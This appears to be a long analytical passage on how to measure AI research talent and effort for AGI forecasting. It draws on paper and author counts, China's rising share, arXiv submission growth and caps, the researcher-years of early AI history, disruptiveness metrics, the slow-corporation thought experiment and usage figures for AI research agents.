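| The most elite NeurIPS papers, by researchers born in China | about 9% |

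Both NeurIPS figures come from MacroPolo (2019) and use the same year and the same definition of who is Chinese, so the difference between 25% and 9% comes entirely from how selective the rule is. The 11% is based on where people worked, and many researchers born in China worked abroad. The choice of conferences may also have lowered it. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* notes that the previous edition of the survey had relied almost entirely on English-speaking conferences in the West.

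China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 10% in 2000 to 28% in 2018 and seems to have changed little since. Stanford HAI puts it at 17.8% in 2024, but 39% of that year's publications in its data have no country listed. China has about 29% of the rest.

China's share of the most influential work has increased more. Chinese institutions contributed to 33 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2021 and to 41 of the top 100 for 2024. The American figure fell from 64 to 46. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. This is decent evidence that the quality of Chinese work improved, because if China had been adding only routine papers, we would expect its share of all papers to rise but its share of the top 100 to stay the same.

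Citations exaggerate the change somewhat if researchers prefer to cite others in their own region. Stanford HAI reports that between 2014 and 2018, more than half of the citations to East Asian AI journal papers came from East Asia, while about a third of those to North American papers came from North America. A region that publishes more therefore tends to receive more citations even if its papers are no better.

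The country a researcher lives in matters little for a forecast of AGI, so China's growth matters mainly if it added elite researchers to the world rather than only moving them. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of top researchers with a first degree from China were working there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. If there were 300 such researchers in both years, the number working in China would have risen from about 100 to 210 with no increase in the world total.

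But few of the Chinese researchers who had emigrated by 2019 seem to have gone home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the later moves of MacroPolo's sample of 675 NeurIPS authors from 2019. Of 100 Chinese researchers who had been working in the United States, 87 were still there by 2025, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere, according to the news site KrASIA. China's gains must therefore have come mostly from people outside that group, many of them probably too young to have published in 2019.

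Those younger researchers come from universities that are now well represented at the top. At the 2025 conference that City AM describes, nine of the ten most common undergraduate institutions were Chinese. The pool of potential elite researchers has probably widened, so average quality need not have fallen as the field grew. However, these selective conferences may also have become easier to get into.

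### Whether the elite has grown more slowly

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, according to MacroPolo. By this measure, the elite grew 23% a year, compared with 8.8% for the field as a whole, based on all AI publications.

Some of the increase came from a rise in the acceptance rate from 21.6% to 25.6%. The figures imply that submissions grew from about 6,600 to 10,400, or 16% a year. At the old acceptance rate, the conference would have accepted about 2,250 papers in 2022. Even the 16% growth rate is a better measure of NeurIPS's popularity than of talent, because researchers who used to send their papers elsewhere may now prefer NeurIPS.

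Conference papers in general give the opposite result. In Stanford HAI's data, conferences published 37% of AI papers in 2013 and 24% in 2024. The number of conference papers rose from about 37,000 to 62,000, or 4.7% a year. Treating these papers as the field's better work would suggest that good research has grown about half as fast as the total. The 4.7% rate is close to the 4.3% that Price's square-root law would predict for the elite of a field growing by 8.8% a year.

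The agreement is probably a coincidence. Many conferences are not selective. The database also now lists another 62,500 publications as preprints, some of which will later appear at a conference, and Stanford HAI warns that this delay may explain part of the recent decline. Journal papers, which made up most of the rest, are not obviously worse than conference papers.

One can also count important results directly. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable AI models, which it selects for reasons such as record performance, historical significance or many citations. The list has 33 models from 2014 and 95 from 2025, after a peak of 119 in 2023. Growth from 2014 to 2025 averages 10% a year, close to the growth of papers and authors. But a model that took eight people counts the same as one that took 3,000, and the people who choose notable models may list only about as many as they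 can keep track of.

This evidence gives little support to the idea that the elite has grown far more slowly than the field, at least if "elite" means roughly the top fifth of researchers. Author counts at leading conferences rose at about the same rate as papers, and NeurIPS papers rose faster. A headcount growth rate of around 10% therefore seems a reasonable starting point for quality-weighted effort too. We can't tell from these data whether the top 0.1% of researchers has grown far more slowly than the field, because every measure narrow enough to identify them either has a fixed size or relies on citations.

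Studies of citation inequality don't measure how good researchers are in absolute terms, because the top 1% would still receive the same share of citations if every researcher became half as good.

A better test would hold the standard constant. Referees could judge random samples of papers from 2015 and 2025 by how much each paper added to what people knew when it appeared. If 5% of the earlier papers and 2% of the later ones met the same high standard, the elite would have grown more slowly than the field. But the referees would know which of the older ideas had succeeded. They would have to learn to ignore that knowledge or judge only papers that never became famous, which would exclude the work that matters most.

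### Research that companies don't publish

All measures based on papers miss work that companies don't publish. TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* notes that Element AI acknowledged this in its 2019 survey. The leading companies still published a great deal then, and the omission is more serious now that they publish less.

According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities produced one. Yet the number of top-100 publications from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Company researchers more likely stopped publishing their best results than became much less capable, since their models were pulling ahead at the same time. Companies also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models.

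If a shrinking share of elite researchers publish their best work, counts based on papers can greatly understate the group's growth. Suppose the number of elite researchers rises by 10% a year for ten years, while the share who publish their best work falls from 80% to 40%. The true number grows 2.6-fold, but a count of those who publish grows only 1.3-fold, or 2.6% a year.

Citation counts can also overstate the number of elite researchers. When a company does publish a report on a large model, it may list hundreds or thousands of contributors, and a rule that credits everyone listed on a highly cited paper will count them all as elite. Researchers using citation counts for recent years should probably leave such reports out, or count only the people the company names as leading the work.

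### Citations that arrive late

A paper needs several years to collect most of its citations, so any count of the most recent elite is provisional. The ranking of the top 100 publications of 2024 can still change, which might erase some of industry's decline.

When a field grows steadily, citation delay distorts the size of the measured elite more than its growth rate. If researchers always take ten years to reach 1,000 citations, those who pass that threshold in 2025 come from the field as it was in 2015. Their number is too low, but it grows as fast as the field did ten years earlier. If the field's growth rises from 9% to 20% a year, however, a citation-based elite will keep growing at 9% for another decade and will appear to forecasters to be falling behind.

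Shorter citation windows reduce the delay but make luck more important. Counting citations over two years instead of ten favours papers on fashionable subjects or by people who are already well known.

### AI-assisted papers and the arXiv cap

The recent jump in papers per person extends beyond mathematics. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions across all subjects in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth therefore rose from 9.6% a year over the first eight years to 40% a year over the last two. The Chinese reporter 闻乐 (2026) notes that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold over those last two years, which is at least 145% a year.

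The number of AI researchers can't have grown nearly that much. Boboris writes that submissions per author are rising sharply at open repositories generally, and attributes this partly to AI tools that make research faster and easier.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced what it calls a stopgap limit of two submissions a month per person, with no more than three under consideration at a time. Gault (2026) reports that moderators had seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting large numbers of poor papers. If so, a list of the most prolific AI authors of 2026 would include a fair number of researchers who are not elite.

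The cap won't restore the old link between papers and people. It applies to the person who submits a paper, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) explains, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. Five colleagues who each submit two papers a month could put all five names on 120 papers a year. Submissions also didn't fall at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September.

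Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to the time of volunteer moderators. She argues that researchers who use AI agents can now go from a question to a result in days, and that their papers are still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She may well be right about many of these papers, and AI has recently contributed to some very important results. But more papers per researcher will inflate a headcount estimate whether the papers are good or bad. If each researcher now produces twice as much real work, a forecaster should count that as higher output per researcher-year, not as twice as many researchers.

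Counting only papers at selective conferences partly protects measures of elite researchers from weak papers, because referees reject most of them, but submitting more papers still raises a researcher's chance of being counted. If each paper independently has a 25% chance of acceptance, someone who submits four has a 68% chance of becoming a top-venue author that year, compared with 25% for someone who submits one. Requiring repeated acceptances favors frequent submitters even more. Forecasters can reduce the problem by using paper counts only through 2024 and extending the series with payroll records or surveys of how many people work on AI.

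The table lists the growth rates and the main fault of each measure. Where a source gives only totals, the rate is calculated from those totals.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed AI papers | two decades to 2019 edition of the AI Index | 11.4% | Assumes constant papers per person |
| AI publications in computer science | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | English only, and the definition of AI can widen |
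| AI papers on arXiv | 2010–2019 | about 40% | Existing researchers began posting preprints |
| arXiv submissions, all subjects | 2024–2026 | 40% | AI tools raise papers per person |
| arXiv submissions in the AI category | 2024–2026 | over 145% | Same, and many weak papers |
| Attendance at large AI conferences | 2011–2018 | 21% | Includes recruiters and repeat visitors |
| Authors at 21 leading conferences | 2015–2018 | 10.8% | Misses unpublished company research |
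| AI conference papers | 2013–2024 | 4.7% | Many are not selective, and recent ones are missing |
| Papers accepted by NeurIPS | 2019–2022 | 23% | Rises with submissions and the acceptance rate |
| Notable AI models | 2014–2025 | 10% | Depends on the judgement of those who compile the list |
| 100 most-cited AI publications | any | 0% | Fixed size |
| Researchers above a citation threshold | any | no reliable figure | Citations inflate and arrive late |

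## The historical record of AI's founding decades

Databases of papers and citations cover AI poorly before 1980, so for those years a forecaster has to rely on histories, funding proposals and membership counts. A year of a founder's work seems to have mattered far more than a year of a typical researcher's work today. Whether a forecast should give the founder's year more weight depends on why it mattered more.

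### How many people worked on AI before 1980

The field started very small. In 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed a "2 month, 10 man study" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 towards it, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1963, McCarthy's new project at Stanford had six people, according to Nils Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009).

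For the following years, the best figures come from conferences and from SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. Nilsson (2009), in *Conferences, Books, and Funding*, reports that the first large AI conference had 63 papers from nine countries. The historian Thomas Haigh collected the SIGART figures for *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM.

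| Year | Number | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 10 | Researchers planned for the Dartmouth workshop |
| 1969 | about 600 | People at the first international AI conference |
| 1969 | about 620 | SIGART members |
| 1973 | 128 | Members of the Stanford AI laboratory |
| 1973 | 1,241 | SIGART members |
| 1977 | nearly 1,000 | Registrants at the international AI conference |
| 1978 | 3,500 | SIGART members |

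SIGART's membership grew by 23% a year from 1973 to 1978, a period that many accounts describe as an "AI winter" of lost funding. But its members included people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them, and the 128 people at Stanford probably included support staff. I estimate from these figures that between 300 and 1,000 people did AI research full time in 1980.

If the field grew at a steady rate from 10 people in 1956 to 300 or 1,000 in 1980, it accumulated about 2,000 to 5,000 researcher-years. The 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019 would have accumulated as many in one to three months.

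Assuming constant growth over the whole history of AI gives a lower total. Going from 10 people in 1956 to 22,400 in 2019 requires growth of 13% a year, which implies only about 190 researchers in 1980 and 1,450 researcher-years up to then. That looks too low, given the size of Stanford's laboratory alone. Publications also grew faster in the early decades. Jonah Sinick and a co-author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who proposed measuring AI research in "quality-adjusted researcher years", found that AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995 (at least 15% a year), then grew by about 50% every five years from 1995 to 2010 (8% a year). Assuming constant growth may therefore understate early effort by a factor of up to three or four, even before adjusting for quality.

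### How the early researchers were chosen

The Dartmouth proposal called for "a carefully selected group of scientists", but the four men who wrote it mostly knew one another already. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had brought John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky to Bell Laboratories in 1953. Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's first large commercial computer, invited McCarthy to spend the summer of 1955 at IBM.

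Funding was just as informal. McCarthy and Minsky got their project at MIT by talking to the director of an electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they agreed to supervise some of a group of six mathematics graduate students.

AI research grew after 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research. ARPA gave large sums to a few well-connected laboratories without formal competition. At MIT, about a third of a $2.3 million yearly computing budget went to AI. McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1969) requested almost $2 million for 18 months in *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*. The budget for the project's main group covered 7 professors (most of them part-time), 20 research staff (including 8 systems programmers)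 and 20 student assistants.

The field had grown beyond a handful of founders. On the growth paths above, researchers contributed only 120 to 150 researcher-years from 1956 to 1962, and most of the work before 1980 came from people who joined later, many of them students.

### Ability, difficulty and influence

The early researchers may have achieved so much per head because they were more able than today's researchers, because their problems were easier, or because their results have had longer to influence others. Only ability belongs in a quality weight, but people often confuse these three explanations.

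Suppose a typical AI researcher of today, with no knowledge of anything discovered after 1956, had joined the Dartmouth group. If that researcher had achieved as much as the group's members did, the founders would owe their success to the problems they worked on and their timing. If the researcher had achieved half as much, the founders should get a weight of 2.

Suppose the average founder has had 12 times as much influence as the average later researcher. If easier problems account for a factor of three and a longer period of influence for a factor of two, ability accounts for the remaining factor of 12 / (3 × 2) = 2. A forecaster who used 12 as the quality weight would overstate the founders' ability sixfold.

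### Whether early researchers were abler

The early laboratories had some remarkable people. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, were AI specialists: Minsky, McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Six of the about 50 researchers, programmers and students in Stanford's 1969 budget later won it (McCarthy, Donald Knuth, Robert Floyd, Edward Feigenbaum, Raj Reddy and Alan Kay). The budget also includes Joshua Lederberg, who had already won a Nobel Prize for work in genetics.

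No laboratory of 50 people could expect that today, partly because there is still only one Turing Award a year, while the number of computer scientists has grown enormously. Prizes also depend on being in a new field early. Knuth, Floyd and Kay won mainly for work outside AI, which is evidence of their ability but also shows that they spent only part of their time on AI. Shannon, probably the most eminent person at Dartmouth, turned to other subjects after the workshop, so he contributed very few AI researcher-years.

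Some of the founders' prominence also came from their position. At the 1977 international conference, Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and their academic descendants gave six of the nine invited papers, although nearly 1,000 people attended. This may be because they were the best speakers available or because they had trained the people who chose the speakers.

The people running the laboratories described talent as scarce. In the 1969 proposal, McCarthy and colleagues name "the lack of well-trained and well-motivated scientists" as an important limitation on AI. They add that it had taken a long time to assemble good computer scientists whose main interest was vision. They had some reason to stress the shortage, since they were asking for money to train graduate students, but their account still counts against the assumption that early AI attracted only the best.

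Even a very strong founding group would not justify an enormous weight. Among the physicists studied by Sinatra and colleagues, the top 1% had between 3% and 7% of the group's predictable productivity, so each was equivalent to about three to seven average physicists. If everyone in early AI had been as good as that top 1%, the right weight would be 3 to 7. If a quarter of them were that good and the rest were average, it would be about 1.5 to 2.5. I find the lower range much more believable for the whole period, though I can't easily rule out a weight of about 5 for the few people active before 1962. AI researchers may also differ in productivity more than physicists who have all stayed in research for 20 years.

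One could improve these guesses by using honours that people won before they joined AI, such as places in mathematics competitions or selective fellowships. Minsky, for example, was a Junior Fellow at Harvard. A fall in the share of newcomers with such honours, say from 30% in the 1960s to 3% now, would be much better evidence of falling ability than a list of famous names, provided the honours had not become scarcer relative to the number of students.

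### Whether early problems were easier

A graduate student in the 1960s could open up a whole field. Lawrence Roberts's 1963 MIT thesis described perhaps the first program that could identify solid objects in photographs and work out their position in space. The program found edges by looking for sharp changes in brightness within squares of four pixels, a method that can be written in one line. Somebody had to think of it, but researchers today no longer have the chance to start computer vision.

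Other problems turned out to be very hard. In 1966 Seymour Papert planned for MIT's summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system, and MIT was still working on vision decades later. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

Early researchers also had terrible tools. In hindsight, the Dartmouth proposal looks wrong to have argued that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers, rather than the computers' capacity. Takeo Kanade wrote an early face-recognition program for a machine with 20 kilobytes of memory, and was proud to test it on 1,000 images when others considered ten a large experiment. In the 1970s, a speech-recognition program at IBM took about an hour to decode one sentence. McCarthy and colleagues complained in 1969 that building a suitable shared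 computer system had delayed their research on vision and robotics.

In AI's founding decades, good ideas were probably easier to find and, because computers were weak, much harder to test. Neither condition changes how able the researchers were. If a forecast includes a measure of computing power, it should account for the weak computers there.

In Davidson's preferred model, early researcher-years don't need extra weight for easier problems either, because every 1% increase in total effort has the same chance of success. In the earlier example of a field that grows from 10 people to 10,000, a 1% increase takes about two researcher-years at the end of the first decade and 930 at the end of the 64 years, so one early researcher-year already counts as much as about 500 late ones. Multiplying early years by ten because the problems were easy would count the same thing twice.

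### Where three lasting ideas came from

The most natural argument for giving extra weight to researcher-years from AI's founding decades is that modern AI still uses ideas from that period. The history of three of these ideas is better evidence that the early work was influential than that the early researchers were unusually able.

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that multiplies each input by an adjustable strength, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is high enough. After a mistake, it adjusts the strengths towards the right answer. Modern neural networks contain enormous numbers of similar units. By then, Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells, and Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark had simulated a neural network on a computer by 1955, as Nilsson describes. If Rosenblatt had gone into another field,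 somebody else would probably have built something like a perceptron within a few years.

Backpropagation is the standard method for training networks with many layers. It needs far less computation than the method Oliver Selfridge proposed in 1958 for improving Pandemonium, a layered system for recognising patterns such as printed letters. Selfridge's method was to make small changes to the strengths of the system's connections, test each change and keep whatever helped most. In a network with a million connections, a single step of this kind needs at least a million tests. Backpropagation works backwards from the error and calculates the effect of every connection at once, using roughly as much computation as a few tests.

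Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general method behind backpropagation in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos discussed applying it to neural networks in the 1970s, and it became popular after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their results in 1986. A count of AI researchers in 1970 would not have included Linnainmaa. The 16-year gap also suggests a shortage of people who saw the method's use and had computers fast enough to try it, since the formula was already available.

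In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, without being shown the right answer. Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis covered "neural-analog reinforcement systems", and Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with experience. In 1960 Donald Michie built a machine from matchboxes and glass beads that learned noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position on the board and each colour of bead for a move. Michie chose the machine's move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. He added beads of the drawn colours after a win and removed the drawn beads after a defeat, so good moves became more likely. Richard Sutton, Andrew Barto and others developed most of the modern theory in the 1980s.

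Several people reached each of these ideas independently, like the multiple discoveries that Merton studied. Losing any one of those people would therefore have set the field back much less than the idea's later influence suggests. All three ideas also needed decades of further work before anyone knew how good they were. If the 1950s and 1960s get a third of the credit for modern neural networks, the other two thirds belong to researcher-years that founder-centred histories tend to treat as routine.

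### Approaches that did not last

A list of lasting ideas leaves out most of what early researchers did. Stanford's 1969 proposal did not list neural networks among its research areas. The laboratory worked on logic, theorem proving, robot arms and programs that used explicit rules, and all four of AI's early Turing Award winners preferred this symbolic approach. McCarthy and colleagues wrote at the time that people had followed "many blind alleys" and were still doing so. According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, a colleague warned the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge that his planned history of AI through failed ideas would be very long.

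A forecaster in 1971 would have had no reason to give James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, more weight than the other researchers in ARPA's speech recognition project. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand speech. Most groups gave their programs information about grammar, the speaker and the likely topic. The Bakers relied on statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another. ARPA ended the project without funding the planned continuation, but the Bakers' approach led to the best-selling dictation software of the 1990s.

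The failed approaches should still get some weight. Some produced useful tools, such as McCarthy's programming language LISP, whose automatic memory management influenced Java and many other languages. More importantly, forecasters like Davidson learn from failed attempts to build AGI, and work on theorem provers was a real attempt.

We also know which approaches from the 1960s lasted, but not which from the 2020s will. Suppose 10% of the effort in every decade goes into approaches that last. Someone who counts only that 10% for the 1960s but all the effort for the 2020s will find a tenfold rise in quality that never happened. The opposite error is to compare the famous ideas of the 1960s with an average week of research today, which makes quality seem to have fallen when it has not.

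### Old papers in crowded fields

Citations can't settle the matter, because old papers have an advantage in large fields. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a subject publishes more papers each year, a larger share of citations goes to the papers that are already the most cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, the shares changed like this:

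| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 1% of papers | Citations to the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | 5.7% |

The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in a large field, and a new paper is less likely ever to join it. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read rely on well-known papers, and that new ideas compete with so many others that few get sustained attention.

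AI had about 258,000 publications in 2024, so on this account its older classics should hold an unusually strong position. A founder's paper can keep gaining citations partly because thousands of later authors need something familiar to cite. If so, citations overstate how much better early researchers were than later ones.

The study could also mean that large fields make slower progress per person. That would justify letting effort grow more slowly than headcount, as economists do when they raise the number of researchers to a power below 1, but this adjustment would apply even if all researchers were equally able. AI fits the pattern imperfectly. Deep learning replaced much of the field's established literature after 2012, while the field was growing quickly, and the 2017 transformer paper became one of the most cited in science within a few years. However, Chu and Evans do find that new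 papers that reach the top of a large field tend to get there fast.

### Declining disruptiveness

Another way to compare decades is to ask whether a paper makes earlier work obsolete. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) tried this in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, looks at later papers that cite either the paper in question or the papers in its reference list:

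CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that later papers that cite the paper usually don't cite the earlier work it refers to.

The average disruptiveness score of social science papers, measured five years after publication, fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010. In the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to 0 over the same period. For patents on computers and communications, it fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers multiplied.

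Much of this may come from the measure. Authors now cite more papers than they used to. The forum post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* looks at that trend in AI as a possible sign that researchers have more to learn. But longer reference lists also lower the CD index directly. Here is a hypothetical paper that eight later papers cite, first with a short reference list and then with a long one:

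| Later papers that cite | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Only the paper | 6 | 3 |
| The paper and its references | 2 | 5 |
| Only the references | 2 | 22 |
| CD index | 0.4 | −0.07 |

The paper is equally original in both cases. Missing data cause a worse problem. If a database has no references for a paper, b and c are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that such records become rarer over time and attributed the reported decline to them. Most of the papers recorded without references did have them in the original documents. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains when these records are left out. I would not put much weight on the size of the decline until others agree on how to measure it.

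Even a real decline in disruptiveness would be poor evidence that researchers have become less able. Park, Leahey and Funk also found the decline among Nobel Prize-winning papers and in the most prestigious journals, where an influx of weaker researchers should have had little effect. This suggests that problems have become harder or citation habits have changed. If a forecaster measured quality-weighted effort by the number of highly disruptive papers, its growth rate would be close to zero, implying that all the scientists of 2010 contributed about as much in a year as the far smaller number working in 1945.

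## Expert judgement on talent and AI agents in AI companies

Today's leading AI companies keep most of their results to themselves, unlike AI's early laboratories, which left proposals, theses and papers that anyone can read. The best-informed judges of how much a top researcher contributes are therefore the companies' own staff and the few outsiders they let in, and even these people can't share everything they learn. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

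Experiments outside the companies have also become harder to run. METR (2026) compared how software developers worked with and without AI, but those keen on AI increasingly refused to work without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR treats its result as a probable lower bound on how much AI helps.

### Estimates of research taste

The AI Futures Project's model of how AI could automate AI research includes an explicit figure for one kind of talent, research taste, which is the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In the model, a researcher three standard deviations above the median, roughly the best one in a thousand, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.55.

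This spread is almost the same as the one Sinatra and colleagues found for Q, the lasting part of a physicist's citation record. A physicist three standard deviations above the median has about 4 times the median Q. If taste follows the assumed curve, the top 1% of researchers have 2.9% of the total, compared with 3.1% for Q. The agreement between an assumption about AI companies and citation data from physics is mildly reassuring. Neither spread supports giving one researcher 50 times the weight of another.

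The assumption may still undervalue the people at the top. In a company of 1,000 researchers with this spread, three people with taste scores of 3.7 supply only 1% of the total. But if those three decide what everyone else works on, their taste affects all the company's experiments, and adding up individual scores misses most of their influence.

There seems to be no large published survey of AI researchers on how much more a top colleague achieves than a median one. The answers would probably depend on the wording, as they do for other questions about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. "Achieves" is no clearer than "AGI", since it could refer to useful experiments, the success of finished models, or what the company would lose if the person left.

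### The slow-corporation thought experiment

Some people find it easier to compare whole companies than individual researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, describe three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, 10 million years' use of an H100, a common AI chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
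| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | All at the median of a leading company | The usual mix | All world-class |
| Researcher-years | 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

Greenblatt compares three hypothetical AI companies. SlowCorp has fewer, slower and weaker staff than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has AI researchers who match the best humans and think 50 times as fast, giving them 50 years of working time per calendar year. Most people would expect SlowCorp to do badly, and Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its own time or less to match all of SlowCorp's progress. If worse staffing slows progress that much, then having more, faster and better staff should speed it up by a similar amount. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least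 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20.

Even this guess implies that counting researcher-years would be very misleading. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp but makes only 20 times as much progress. So a world-class researcher-year at AutomatedCorp contributes less than 1% as much as an ordinary one at NormalCorp, because so many people share the same chips.

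The thought experiment changes speed, numbers and quality all at once, so the guess of 20 doesn't show how much each of them matters. A formula of Greenblatt's that appears in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, can separate them roughly:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that large workforces are hard to coordinate, so that a 50-fold increase beyond 4,000 people is worth only about 3.2 times as much labour (50^0.3). For quality, we can use the AI Futures Project's figure. NormalCorp's average taste is 1.1 times the median, so raising everyone to 3.7 increases it 3.4-fold. With computing held constant, the formula gives:

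| Change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp | Equivalent increase in labour | Increase in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times the speed | 50-fold | 8.6-fold |
| 50 times the staff | 3.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 3.4 times the average taste | 3.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| All three | 544-fold | 32-fold |

On these assumptions, hiring 196,000 more people is worth about as much as making the existing 4,000 as good as the best. Quality could matter even more, because a researcher with better taste runs fewer useless experiments and so saves computing as well as labour. If taste multiplied progress directly, the third row would show a 3.4-fold increase.

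### Objections to the comparison

Making staff worse may do more harm than making them better does good, especially if progress depends on a few outstanding people. SlowCorp has lost those people, while AutomatedCorp has only gained more of them. How much this matters depends on whether a company's quality follows its average researcher or its best one:

| A company's quality depends on | Everyone becomes median | Everyone becomes as good as the best |
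|---|---|---|
| Its average researcher | Falls by 9% | Rises 3.4-fold |
| Its best researcher | Falls by 73% | Stays the same |

Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge the problem and suggest shifting every researcher down or up by the gap between the median and the best, which would make the two changes symmetrical. But AutomatedCorp's best researchers would then be far better than any human, and few people have useful intuitions about researchers that good.

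Computing power raises a similar doubt. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will grow far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water will hardly increase the harvest, because land limits it. Chips might limit AutomatedCorp in the same way. Greenblatt replies that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years before 2025 without becoming useless for lack of researchers, so progress doesn't seem to require a narrow balance between computing power and researchers.

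That reply is weaker than it looks because the computing needed for an informative experiment also grew, since many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. If progress depends on the number of experiments at close to full scale, that number may have changed far less than total computing. AutomatedCorp could avoid some of the problem by building smaller models and running many experiments near their size. But it would lose the benefits of scale, and nobody knows how quickly better methods would make up for that loss.

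Dropping SlowCorp into a world whose methods suit NormalCorp is also unfair. With 625,000 chips per person and only a week to use them, it couldn't complete a normal training run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its experiments long ago and would do better than most people imagine. Part of SlowCorp's expected failure comes from the sudden change, so reversing the comparison would exaggerate AutomatedCorp's advantage.

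Greenblatt and Lifland's best defence is to imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than we do and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. To them, our companies would look rather like AutomatedCorp. They could use the same objections to argue that faster and better staff would hardly help, and they would be wrong if we outperform them. The argument shows that we shouldn't assume human researchers happen to be at the point where extra labour stops being useful, but only experiments that vary staff and computing separately could show where that point is.

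### AI agents as research labour

AI companies already do research with AI agents, which they can copy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A workday here is eight hours, so this is about one agent running around the clock for each person at work.

The cost of the agents gives a different ratio. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and someone at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. An average American developer on $183,000 a year earns about $730 per working day. By cost, the median researcher had the equivalent of 0.8 of a developer, and someone at the 90th percentile had about 10. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day by November,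 equal to the pay of 31 developers.

Running time and cost measure what goes into the agents' work. OpenAI's November figures, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises, concern what comes out:

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work, March 2026 | 23% |
| 2–4 hours of human work, October 2026 | 46% |
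| 4–8 hours of human work, March 2026 | 13% |
| 4–8 hours of human work, October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

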